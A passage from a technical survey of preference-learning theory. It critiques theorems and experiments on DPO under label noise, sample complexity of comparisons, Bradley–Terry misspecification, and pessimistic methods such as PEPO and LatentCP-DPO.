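for an unspecified constant $c'$. Even if $c'$ is large, this expression is negative until $Q$ reaches about 143,000 for one concept and 161,000 for ten. Below that the theorem, as stated, guarantees nothing. Most of the problem seems to come from a crude simplification. If we put the narrower clusters into the more detailed lemma of the 2024 proof, the part of the failure probability that does not involve $c'$ drops below 1 at between 640 and 3,200 examples per cluster for ten concepts, depending on $Z$.

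An upper bound on the error establishes how many examples are enough, not how many are necessary, so it does not support Im and Li's further claim that the number per value "must" grow with the logarithm of $K$. In this model far fewer would be enough. At $Q=880$ the permitted standard deviation is about 0.001, so in 4,096 dimensions a typical embedding lies less than 0.07 from its cluster's mean, while the two means are 2 apart. The difference between a single fitting example and a single non-fitting one has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the true direction. One example per cluster would therefore classify practically every new statement correctly, and the hundreds in the table come from the method of proof.

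### How the persona data compare with the assumptions

Im and Li test the theory on the persona dataset, where every concept has the same two answers. Once $K$ is at least 2, this breaks the rule that no two concepts may share a pair of answers. The violation is fairly harmless. When another concept has equal numbers of fitting and non-fitting statements, the shared vector $c$ contributes $+2\ell^2$ through each fitting statement and $-2\ell^2$ through each non-fitting one, and these contributions cancel at the first step. Margins then start to rise at an average rate of $\beta^2/(K\tau)$, well inside the theorem's range of one eighth to five times that rate.

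The geometry is a bigger problem. The next table uses the measurements on Llama-3.1-8B for the behaviours with separations of 18.26 and 5.09.

| Quantity | Allowed by the theorems | Persona data |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the shared vector, relative to half the separation | At most 0.5 | About 15 and 52 |
| Typical distance from the cluster mean, relative to the separation | At most 0.035 | About 2.2 and 8 |
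| Examples per cluster, for $d=4096$ | At least 820 | 500 |

Collecting more statements would fix the problem in the last row but not the one in the row above it. The limit on $\rho$ shrinks as $Q$ grows, so the theorem requires tighter clusters when we have more data, but new statements from the same source would be as scattered as the old ones.

In one of two checks of their assumptions on Llama-2-7B, Im and Li tested whether concepts are perpendicular by averaging the cosine similarities between embeddings from different personas. The average was high at first and close to zero after they subtracted the component shared by all embeddings. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scatter of individual statements pulls the average towards zero. With the Llama-3.1-8B figures, two concepts with identical directions and separations of 18.26 would add only about 0.05 to it.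 Comparing the personas' difference vectors would test perpendicularity directly.

In the second check, which concerned the normal distributions, Im and Li scaled embeddings to an average length of 1 and found an average squared distance of 0.227 from a persona's mean. They describe this as relatively small, but it is about 50 times what the revised theorem permits. They also report a Frobenius norm of 0.058 for the covariance matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If the variance were equal in all 4,096 directions, that norm would be about 0.004. Together, the two figures correspond to variance spread over roughly 15 directions, so the assumption of equal variance fails badly.

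### Training on one to sixteen personas

For their main experiment, Im and Li fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 randomly chosen personas, using 90% of the statements for training and the rest for testing. With more personas, the average margin at any given step was smaller on both training and test statements, the loss fell more slowly, and accuracy rose more slowly. They repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B.

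The slower growth agrees with the theorem's factor of $1/K$, but it would occur even if the personas had no effect on each other. With batches of 128 statements, an epoch takes about 7 steps for one persona and 113 for sixteen, so by step 7 the one-persona model has trained on all its data and the sixteen-persona model on only a sixteenth of its data. Plotting the margins against epochs would remove this effect and show whether the personas also interfere with each other.

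The optimiser, AdamW, also complicates the comparison because it rescales its steps, which partly makes up for the smaller gradient of each concept. If the difference vectors are perpendicular and their coordinates look random, the gain per persona on the first step shrinks only by a factor of $\sqrt K$, or to a quarter for sixteen personas. Each value of $K$ also used its own set of personas. The single-persona run used "subscribes to rule utilitarianism", which did not appear in the two-persona run, so part of the difference between those curves may come from how well separated these particular personas are. Averaging over many random choices of personas for each $K$ would address this.

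### What wrong labels do to the first update

All of this assumes correct labels, but annotators make mistakes. In their 2025 paper on noisy feedback, Im and Li cite estimates that over a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. They study two kinds of label noise. In mislabelled data, each label flips with the same probability $\varepsilon$. In uncertain data, the annotator picks the better answer with probability $\sigma(\Delta r^*/\omega)$, where $\Delta r^*$ is the true difference in reward between the answers. A larger $\omega$ makes the choice more random. Most errors fall on pairs whose answers are nearly equally good.

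If labels are flipped at random with probability $\varepsilon$, each flipped statement adds its embedding to the update with the wrong sign. On average, this multiplies the first update by $1-2\varepsilon$. The average update still points in the right direction, along the difference $b$ between the group means, but the random error from having a limited sample does not shrink. That error falls as $1/\sqrt N$, so keeping the same ratio of signal to error takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data.

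This also explains why separation protects against noise. On Llama-3.1-8B, the behaviour with separation 18.26 and 36% of its labels flipped has the same average update length as the one with separation 5.09 and no flipped labels.

### Theorem 3.3

Im and Li's noise theorem models embeddings as points on a sphere, because the final normalisation layer in models like Llama gives them nearly equal lengths. On Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation of the lengths was below 1% of the average. The positive and negative examples each follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. Its density is proportional to $e^{\kappa\,\mu\cdot x}$, where $\mu$ is the mean direction and $\kappa$ measures how tightly the points cluster around it. The theorem uses the rescaled concentration $\gamma=2\kappa/d$ and an angle of $2\psi$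 between the two mean directions.

The main result is a limit on how much noise training can tolerate. For large enough $\psi$ and a short enough training time, the error on new pairs is at most a constant times $\exp\!\big(-d\gamma^2/(5(2+\gamma))\big)$ as long as

$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac12-A\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}},$$

with probability at least $1-\frac4N-\frac{8}{N^2d^2}$. The factor $A$ depends on the angle. Uncertain labels have a version of the same theorem, with a matching noise rate in place of $\varepsilon$ and an extra term of order $1/d$.

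Solving for the number of samples gives

$$\frac{N}{\log N}\;\ge\;\frac{4A^2(2+\gamma)^2}{\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2}.$$

For small $\gamma$ this grows like $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, so half the concentration requires about four times as much data. The noise term agrees with the first-step calculation, apart from the logarithm. The table shows how many pairs are needed at different noise levels when 1,000 would be enough without noise.

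| Flipped labels | Data needed, ignoring the logarithm | Pairs needed, with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 1,700 |
| 25% | 4 times | 4,900 |
| 40% | 25 times | 38,000 |
| 45% | 100 times | 175,000 |

For Llama, the concentration hardly matters in this formula, and the angle matters much more. An average cosine of 0.956 between embeddings and their group's mean corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 22, and raising $\gamma$ further could reduce the requirement by at most a sixth.

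### The angle condition

The full statement of the theorem requires

$$\frac{\gamma}{5(\gamma+2)}-\cos\psi-2\sqrt\delta>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tan\psi\le\sqrt{\log N},$$

where $\delta$ controls the length of training. The first fraction is always below 0.2, so $\cos\psi$ must be below 0.2 as well, which puts the two mean directions more than 157 degrees apart. On Llama-3.1-8B, they are about 8 degrees apart for the better-separated behaviour and 2 degrees for the other. Both groups cluster tightly, but around almost the same direction.

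The two conditions are also hard to meet together. If $\cos\psi$ is below 0.2, then $\tan^2\psi$ is above 24, so $\log N$ must be above 24 too, which takes more than 26 billion samples. In their informal summary, Im and Li require only that $\psi$ be "sufficiently large", which doesn't show how restrictive this is.

The guarantee also requires training to be very short. Since $2\sqrt\delta$ must be below 0.2, $\delta$ is below 0.01, and for DPO the guaranteed period ends before any margin exceeds about 0.01. By then the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.688 at best. The boundary barely turns from the direction of the first update during this period, so one theorem can cover DPO, IPO and SLiC.

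The proof also has a gap. It bounds the sideways error in each group's sample mean by $4/N$, but an average of independent random vectors has an error of order $1/\sqrt N$. The factor $A$ is above 400, which is probably large enough for the theorem to hold once this error is corrected.

Real embeddings pose a difficulty that the near-opposite directions leave out. If a quarter of the labels on 450 fitting and 450 non-fitting statements are flipped at random, one answer will typically be preferred in about 26 more statements than the other. The embeddings all share a component of length 133, so this surplus pushes every statement towards the same answer. For the better-separated behaviour on Llama-3.1-8B, this common push after one step of plain gradient descent is about 12 times as large as the part that distinguishes fitting from non-fitting statements. The model would then order about half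 of the pairs correctly. Later steps can repair this, because pairs with negative margins gain weight, but the theorem does not cover those steps.

One part of Theorem 3.3 needs none of these conditions and holds for any number of samples and any angle. Flipping labels with probability $1-\varepsilon$ is the same as flipping them with probability $\varepsilon$ and then reversing every label, and a model trained on reversed labels makes the opposite predictions. The average errors at $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ therefore add up to 1. This makes the average error exactly one half at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and its second derivative zero there, so accuracy falls roughly linearly near that point.

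### Simulations and two personas

Im and Li first tested the theory on artificial data with $d=512$. They drew points from two von Mises–Fisher distributions, raised the noise rate from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.025, and trained a linear model for ten epochs with each of the three losses. They varied $\gamma$ between 1/8 and 2 and $N$ between 200 and 2,000, and averaged 100 runs for each setting.

With high concentration or many samples, test accuracy stayed close to its noise-free level until the noise was heavy, but with low concentration or few samples it began to drop much sooner. All the curves approached 50% at $\varepsilon=0.5$ in a nearly straight line, as the symmetry argument predicts. No setting met the theorem's conditions: with 2,000 samples, the limit on $\tan\psi$ keeps $\cos\psi$ above 0.34. The simulations therefore support the general pattern over a much wider range than the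 proof covers, but they provide little evidence about the theorem's constants.

The experiments on real data used two behaviours from the persona dataset, whose original labels are cleaner than those of HH-RLHF. Each run fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 90% of the statements for two epochs, or about 18 steps, with $\beta=0.1$ and batches of 100. Under all three losses, accuracy on the remaining 100 or so statements held up to a higher noise rate for "willingness to make acausal trades", the better-separated behaviour, than for "desire to remove safety precautions".

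They then flipped labels in the same way for two other models. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has the largest separations of the three, was the most robust on both behaviours, and Llama-3.2-3B, which has the smallest, was the least robust. Beyond a certain separation, the gains in robustness were small. Three models are not enough to isolate the cause, since they also differ in size and earlier training. Raw distances are also hard to compare between models because they depend on the overall length of the embeddings. Dividing each separation by the spread within its groups would make the comparison fairer, and the average-case accuracy formula also uses that ratio.

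The experiment with uncertain labels needs a "true" reward, which Im and Li built by training a linear classifier on the model's own embeddings. They then chose $\omega$ to produce each average noise rate. To get 25% wrong labels, they needed an $\omega$ of 4.8 for the less separated behaviour and 26 for the better-separated one. At an $\omega$ of about 8, 5% of the labels would be wrong for the better-separated behaviour, compared with 30% to 35% for the less separated one.

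In this set-up, equally uncertain annotators would give cleaner labels for well-separated behaviours. But this is because the set-up takes the reward from the embeddings, which ties preference strength to embedding separation, and human annotators do not see a model's embeddings.

Im and Li also expect the theorem to apply when the flip probability varies from pair to pair, with the average rate in place of $\varepsilon$. This seems safe only if the errors are independent of the content of the answers. If annotators regularly mislabel one kind of statement, the errors do not average out, and the update turns towards the wrong direction however much data there is.

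### Losses that correct for noise

The theorem covers ordinary losses, which treat every label as correct. Other methods change the loss to allow for noise, and Im and Li list several, including robust DPO and cDPO (conservative DPO). Let $f(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$ be the DPO loss for one pair. If we know the flip rate, robust DPO replaces $f$ with

$$f_{\text{robust}}(m)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)f(m)-\varepsilon f(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

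For $\varepsilon=0.25$ this is $1.5f(m)-0.5f(-m)$. The label is right three times in four, and the pair then contributes this amount. When the label is wrong, the margin changes sign and the pair contributes $1.5f(-m)-0.5f(m)$. The average is exactly $f(m)$, the loss with clean labels, so the method is unbiased as long as the flips are random and the assumed rate is correct. Uncertain labels break the first condition, because their errors are concentrated in pairs that are hard to judge.

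cDPO uses $(1-\varepsilon)f(m)+\varepsilon f(-m)$ instead. This loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 1.10 for $\varepsilon=0.25$, so it stops the model from becoming too confident about labels that may be wrong.

Neither correction improves the direction of the first update. At a margin of zero, robust DPO multiplies the slope of the loss by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and cDPO multiplies it by $1-2\varepsilon$. Each factor is the same for every pair, so with plain gradient descent it only changes the learning rate. DPO, robust DPO and cDPO therefore order new pairs almost identically during the short period that Theorem 3.3 covers.

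The correction matters later in training, when margins are large enough for the losses to differ. Suppose 90% of careful annotators would prefer one answer, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so only 70% of the labels favour that answer. With unlimited data and a model that can fit any preference, plain DPO settles at a margin of 0.85 instead of 2.20. The margin is still positive, so implicit-reward accuracy does not suffer, but ranking accuracy can. If $\beta=1$ and the reference model gives the better answer a quarter of the probability of the worse one, training on clean labels would raise this ratio to 2.25. Training on the noisy labels raises it only to 0.58, so the worse answer stays more likely. Robust DPO would restore the ratio to 2.25.

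The correction multiplies the random variation from flipped labels by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so averaging it away takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, the same factor as for ordinary DPO.

Im and Li suggest measuring separation before training and, if it is low, switching to a noise-aware loss such as Dr. DPO. They leave the comparison with such losses to future work. To test the advice, one could train on the less separated behaviour with 25% and 40% of its labels flipped and record both accuracies throughout training. Any advantage of robust DPO should be absent at first and appear later, more clearly in ranking accuracy.

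## How many comparisons are needed

The guarantees so far depend on how long training runs. Statistical theory usually assumes instead that training has reached the lowest loss, and bounds the error caused by limited data. How much data we need depends on whether we want to learn which of two answers people prefer, how strongly they prefer it, or which answer a model should give.

### One pair, labelled many times

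Suppose $n$ annotators label the same pair independently, and each prefers the better answer with probability $p>\tfrac12$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent observations, the majority picks the worse answer with probability at most $e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$. This bound drops to 5% when $n$ reaches $\log 20/\big(2(p-\tfrac12)^2\big)$.

Measuring the strength of the preference, which means estimating its log-odds, is a different task. The standard error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$.

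| Preference probability | True log-odds | Labels to find the winner with 95% confidence | Standard error of the log-odds with 100 labels | Labels for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 150 | 0.20 | 104 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 24 | 0.23 | 133 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 10 | 0.33 | 278 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 7 | 1.01 | 2,525 |

When a preference is strong, a few labels are usually enough to identify the preferred behaviour, but even 100 may give a poor estimate of the preference's strength. At $p=0.99$, 100 annotators all agree 37% of the time, which makes the maximum-likelihood estimate of the log-odds infinite. With one dissenting label the estimate is 4.6, and with three it is 3.5. Hoeffding's bound overstates the number of labels needed to identify the preferred behaviour. An exact calculation gives about 65 at $p=0.6$ and only one at $p=0.99$.

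Implicit-reward accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher. The optimal policy also depends on the size of the score difference, because it multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, an error of 1 in that difference changes the ratio between the two answers' probabilities by a factor of about 22,000.

### Pooling pairs through a linear score

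Preference datasets usually have only one or a few labels per pair, so a learner has to pool information across pairs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) does this with a linear reward, $r(x,y)=\theta^*\cdot\phi(x,y)$. The feature vector $\phi$ is known and has $d$ entries, which typically come from a language model without its last layer. Only $\theta^*$ is unknown, and its estimate $\hat\theta$ minimises the logistic loss.

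Let $z_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two answers in pair $i$, and let $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma\;\le\;\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{R}+e^{-R}} .$$

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted score differences over the pairs in the dataset. $C$ is an unspecified constant, and $R$ is the largest score difference possible under the model. Zhu and colleagues set $R=LB$, where $L$ limits the length of $\phi$ and $B$ limits the length of $\theta$. But two feature vectors of length $L$ can differ by $2L$, so the score difference can reach $2LB$. Their theorem on rankings uses $2LB$, which is the safer value here too.

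The constant $\gamma$ is the smallest variance any label can have. It equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the preference probability for a pair with log-odds $R$. The number of pairs needed for a given error grows as $1/\gamma^2$, so raising the strongest possible preference from 88% to 99% multiplies it by about 112. For large $R$, each further unit multiplies it by about 7.4. In large-sample theory the number grows only as $1/\gamma$, as in the last column of the table, so the bound overstates how many more pairs strong preferences require, although both grow exponentially in $R$.

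Without a value for $C$, the bound gives no dataset size. If $C$ were 1, it would require about 1.5 million pairs for 4,096 features, preferences of up to 88% and a root-mean-square error of 0.5.

The number of comparisons needed also depends on which answers are compared with each other. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identify the margin of the preferences and the connectivity of the comparisons as two quantities that govern sample efficiency. Suppose ten comparisons form a chain, A with B, B with C and so on, each with 100 labels and $p=0.6$. The estimated score difference across each link has a standard error of 0.20, but the difference between the two ends has a standard error of 0.65, because the errors add up along the chain. If one link is missing and each answer has its own free score, the data contain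 no information about how the two parts compare.

A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, was trained on such pairs separately. Zhu and colleagues show that this method still converges to the right scores, but that fitting the ranking as a whole gives more accurate estimates from the same data when the sample is large.

### Good answers have to be in the data

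A policy can be poor even when the scores are accurate on nearly all the comparisons. Suppose annotators have compared answers A and B thousands of times, and C only once, against A. They would prefer A to C 75% of the time, so A's true score is 1.10 higher than C's. C still has a one-in-four chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood puts C's score as far above A's as the model allows, and a policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer will give C. Averaged over both outcomes of that comparison, the policy loses about 0.27 in reward, and comparing A with B more often does not reduce this loss.

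Zhu and colleagues prove that this can happen in their linear setting by constructing a problem with four answers in which the policy based on maximum likelihood loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for every $n>1$. Their remedy, called pessimism, is to judge each policy by its lowest value consistent with the confidence region around $\hat\theta$. In the example, C's true score could still be very low after one comparison, so the pessimistic policy chooses A.

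When $\Sigma$ is invertible, the pessimistic policy's shortfall in reward is at most the error bound above, up to a constant, multiplied by

$$\Big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbb E_x\big[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))-v\big]\Big\|,$$

where $\pi^*(x)$ is the best answer to prompt $x$ and $v$ is a reference vector, such as the most common feature vector in the data. This factor measures coverage. It is large if the best answers differ from the reference in ways that the compared pairs seldom did. Poor answers need no coverage.

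Zhu and colleagues also prove that any method has a shortfall of at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem whose coverage factor is at most $\Lambda$. Pessimism therefore has the best possible dependence on coverage, dimension and sample size. This lower bound does not contain $\gamma$, so it leaves open whether the exponential dependence on the reward range is necessary.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound that also depends on coverage and dimension, and that applies to every purely offline method, including DPO. The paper starts from an earlier result that, when a model rarely produces the better of two answers, the number of samples needed is roughly the coverage coefficient, which can grow exponentially with $1/\beta$. This is because, if a model writes the better answer once in a million attempts,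 annotators will probably not see it until the model has written about a million answers. If a different model wrote the answers in the dataset, that model's coverage determines the number needed.

Pessimism is not always necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, under a coverage condition on the data, a policy based directly on the estimated preferences can come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum with a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\epsilon$. With an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, the number would be proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. At $\epsilon=0.01$, $1/\epsilon$ is 100 and $1/\epsilon^2$ is 10,000. The result applies when the objective penalises drifting from the reference model. The counterexample of Zhu and colleagues has no such penalty, so the policy can put all its probability on an answer that was overrated by chance.

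### From excess loss to accuracy

Ordering pairs correctly takes fewer comparisons than finding a good policy. The calibration inequality of Wills and colleagues limits the accuracy shortfall to $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ for an excess loss of $\varepsilon$. To prove it, let $\eta$ be the true probability that annotators prefer the first answer in a pair, and $q$ the model's prediction of it. The excess loss on the pair is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is at least $2(\eta-q)^2$ by Pinsker's inequality. If the model orders the pair wrongly, $\eta$ and $q$ lie on opposite sides of one half, so the loss of accuracy, $|2\eta-1|$, is at most $2|\eta-q|$. Combining the two inequalities and averaging over pairs gives the result.

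The bound is nearly exact for weak preferences. If annotators split 60 to 40 on every pair and the model narrowly misorders all of them, the excess loss is 0.020 and accuracy falls from 60% to 40%. With a 99-to-1 split, each misordered pair adds at least 0.637 in excess loss, so a model with an average excess loss of 0.02 can misorder at most about 3% of the pairs, which lowers accuracy by about 3 points. For the same excess loss, a dataset of strong preferences gives much better accuracy than the general bound guarantees.

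### Preferences that fit no score

With unlimited data, the excess loss may still not reach zero. DPO compares answers through differences between scores, and Wills and colleagues measure how far real preferences depart from that form. Let $f(A,B)$ be the true log-odds of preferring A to B. For three answers, define

$$\operatorname{curl}=f(A,B)+f(B,C)+f(C,A).$$

If $f$ is a difference of scores, each score is added once and subtracted once, so the curl is zero. The triangle-curl $\mathcal I$ is the average squared curl over random prompts and triples of answers. It is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

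Preferences can have a clear order and still fail this test. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with log-odds of 1. Under the score model, the log-odds between A and C would have to be 2, so the curl is $1+1-1=1$. When the three answers are equally likely and triples are drawn independently, $\mathcal I$ is 0.22. If each answer's score is its average log-odds against a random answer, A scores 2/3, B scores 0 and C scores −2/3. These scores predict the strength of each preference imperfectly but order every pair correctly.

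If C beats A instead, the preferences form a cycle, with a curl of 3 and a triangle-curl of 2. No set of scores can order all three pairs correctly. A predictor that doesn't use scores could agree with annotators on 73% of comparisons between different answers, but a score model can reach at most 58%. By symmetry, the loss is lowest when all three answers have the same score, which is no better than guessing.

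For a model flexible enough to represent the average-log-odds scores, Wills and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable excess loss is at most $\mathcal I/24$. This bound is 0.009 for the ordered example and 0.083 for the cycle. They also prove that the lowest achievable excess loss is at least $\delta^2\mathcal I/6$ if all true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. More data or a larger network cannot eliminate this loss. At $\delta=0.1$, the two bounds differ by a factor of 25, so they give only a rough estimate of its size. Wills and colleagues leave estimating $\mathcal I$ from real preference data to future work.

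### Theorem 12 and its four terms

The finite-sample theorem of Wills and colleagues adds the effects of limited network size and limited data. They consider ReLU networks whose scores they clip to the range from $-B$ to $B$. If the network minimises the loss on $n$ independent pairs, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$\text{excess loss}\;\le\;C_2\,(DW)^{-4h/d}+\frac{\mathcal I}{24}+8\,\mathfrak R_n+2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}},\qquad M=\log(1+e^{2B}).$$

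The first term is the error from limited network size. $D$ and $W$ are the network's depth and width, up to constants and logarithms, $d$ is the number of coordinates needed to describe a prompt and an answer, and $h\le1$ measures the smoothness of the average-log-odds score. When $d$ is large, the term shrinks extremely slowly as the network grows. Even in the smoothest case, $h=1$, halving it requires multiplying $DW$ by 1,024 when $d=40$, and by $2^{1024}$ when $d=4096$. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why networks of practical size work, only why a large enough one would.

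The triangle-curl term does not depend on the network or the amount of data. The third term, $\mathfrak R_n$, is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the networks can fit random signs. It usually falls with more data and rises with network size. Wills and colleagues do not choose a network size for each $n$, so the theorem gives no overall number of comparisons.

The last term allows for an unlucky sample. With $B=2$ and 95% confidence, it is 0.109 for 10,000 pairs, 0.035 for 100,000 and 0.011 for a million. Through the calibration inequality, this term alone allows accuracy shortfalls of 47, 26 and 15 percentage points respectively. Because the inequality adds a second square root, halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many pairs.

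The reward range affects this bound much less than it affects Zhu and colleagues' bound, because $M$ grows roughly as $2B$, whereas $1/\gamma$ grows exponentially in $B$. This again reflects the difference between ordering and measuring. A model that predicts 97% when the truth is 99% has a large error in its log-odds but almost no excess loss.

The theorem does not assume that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, but it does require the two answers in each pair to be independent draws from the same distribution. The mean square of the true log-odds must also be finite, which excludes datasets such as the personas, in which every preference is certain. If training stops short of the minimum, the remaining optimisation error adds to the bound, and a finite-step guarantee would be useful in that case.

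### When the model cannot express the right scores

Even if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, a particular language model may not be able to represent the underlying scores. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then finds the closest scores the model can represent, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result therefore depends on which pairs the developers chose to compare. Pukdee and colleagues describe Bradley–Terry learning in general as a similar projection of the true preference probabilities.

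Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and three answers, A, B and C, which have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. At the start $\theta=0$, so all three are equally likely. Training can raise the probability of A only by lowering that of B, and vice versa.

If nearly all the comparisons are between B and C, DPO raises B's probability to fit the fact that B usually wins. With $\beta=1$, $\theta$ approaches 1. A's probability drops from 33% to 9%, B's rises to 67%, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.85. This happens even with unlimited data, correct labels and a loss minimised exactly. With equal numbers of A–B and A–C comparisons, $\theta$ moves the wrong way once B–C comparisons make up more than about 65% of the data.

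The failure occurs even though the starting model covers every answer, giving each a probability of one third. RLHF with an accurate reward model would avoid the failure. For large $\beta$, RLHF would move $\theta$ to about $-0.5/\beta$ and make A more likely.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an extra variable to the score of every answer in the data. A penalty restricts these variables to changes in reward that would not alter the RLHF policy. In the example, the variables can add 1.5 to the scores of both A and B, so $\theta$ only has to account for the difference of 1 between them. The combined scores fit every pair exactly, however often each pair appears. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a large enough $\beta$, the minimum of this loss is close to the RLHF solution.

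They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on the MMLU-Pro exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO reached 52.0%. The gains are large, but they do not establish that misspecification caused DPO's lower scores. AuxDPO adds two variables for every training pair, and comparing it with other ways of adding variables would help to isolate the cause.

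### Avoiding over-optimisation

Misspecification can make DPO fail with unlimited data, but limited data cause a more familiar problem. In over-optimisation, the training loss keeps improving while the model's answers get worse, because training exploits errors in the estimated reward. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, relate this to two measures of coverage. For a target policy $\pi$ and a data distribution $\pi_{\text{data}}$, let

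$$C(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)} .$$

Guarantees for DPO depend on the largest $C(\pi)$ over all policies, whereas guarantees for pessimistic methods can depend on $C(\pi)$ for the target policy alone. Suppose a prompt has four answers that appear in the data with probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01. If the target policy always gives the most common answer, its coefficient is 1.7. A policy that always gives the rarest answer has a coefficient of 100, the largest of any policy. If the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{C/N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons, the larger coefficient requires 60 times as many comparisons to reach the same bound.

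Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO, such as $\chi^2$PO and DPO+SFT, need access either to the distribution that produced the answers or to a model whose likely answers appear often enough in the data. This requirement is often not met when the answers come from proprietary models. Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, splits the data into $L$ parts and trains a separate DPO-style adapter on each. It then bases each answer's probability on the lowest value among the $L$ models, after adjusting for differences in scale. An answer that looks good in only one part of the data therefore gets a low probability.

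For a finite set of $|\mathcal X|$ prompts and $|\mathcal A|$ answers, and rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, they prove that the shortfall against a target policy $\pi^*$ is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)\,e^{R_{\max}}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2\log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

ignoring logarithms and powers of $R_{\max}$. The shortfall is in expected reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference model. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a policy class that can represent any distribution over answers. The exponential factor appears again, and Barla and colleagues cite a conjecture that no offline method can avoid it.

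This bound is useless as a sample size for a language model because there are too many possible answers. With a thousand prompts and a hundred possible answers to each, $|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2$ is already 10 million, and the space of real texts is vastly larger. At 95% confidence, the theorem also sets the number of models at $L=67$ in that case, and at 16 even for one prompt with two answers. In the experiments, two or three models worked best.

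Those experiments are more encouraging than the bound. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares how models respond to instructions, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's levelled off. At each method's best epoch, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons on Llama and 87.2% on Mistral, against 70.7% and 82.8% for $\chi^2$PO. The DPO checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs was not the best one, so developers cannot rely on that loss to detect over-optimisation. PEPO's disadvantage is that it must run all $L$ models to generate an answer.

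### Pessimism from conformal prediction

In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) base their pessimism on conformal prediction, which turns a model's predictions into sets of outcomes with a chosen probability of containing the true one. They train a pilot model on part of the labelled data, then use a second part to measure how often annotators make choices to which the model gave low probability. For a new pair, the prediction set contains one outcome if the pilot model is confident enough, and usually both if it is not. Finally, they train the policy on unlabelled pairs, assuming the least favourable reward difference compatible with each prediction set.

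The procedure depends on two error rates, $\gamma$ for the predicted preference and a larger $\alpha$ for the hidden reward difference. Suppose $\gamma=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.2$. When the prediction set contains only "A wins", the training target is a preference probability of $1-\gamma/\alpha=0.75$, even if annotators would choose A 95% of the time. When the set contains both outcomes, the target is 0.5.

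By the first theorem of Liu and colleagues, the probability that the true reward difference falls outside its uncertainty set is at most $\alpha(1+\Delta/\gamma)$, where $\Delta$ is the Bradley–Terry model's average error in the preference probabilities. If the model is exact, this bound is $\alpha$, or 20% here. An average error of 5 percentage points doubles it to 40%. The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the calibration pairs and the new pair could swap places without changing their joint distribution. It also holds only on average over pairs, so the true difference may fall outside the set more often for particular kinds of prompt.

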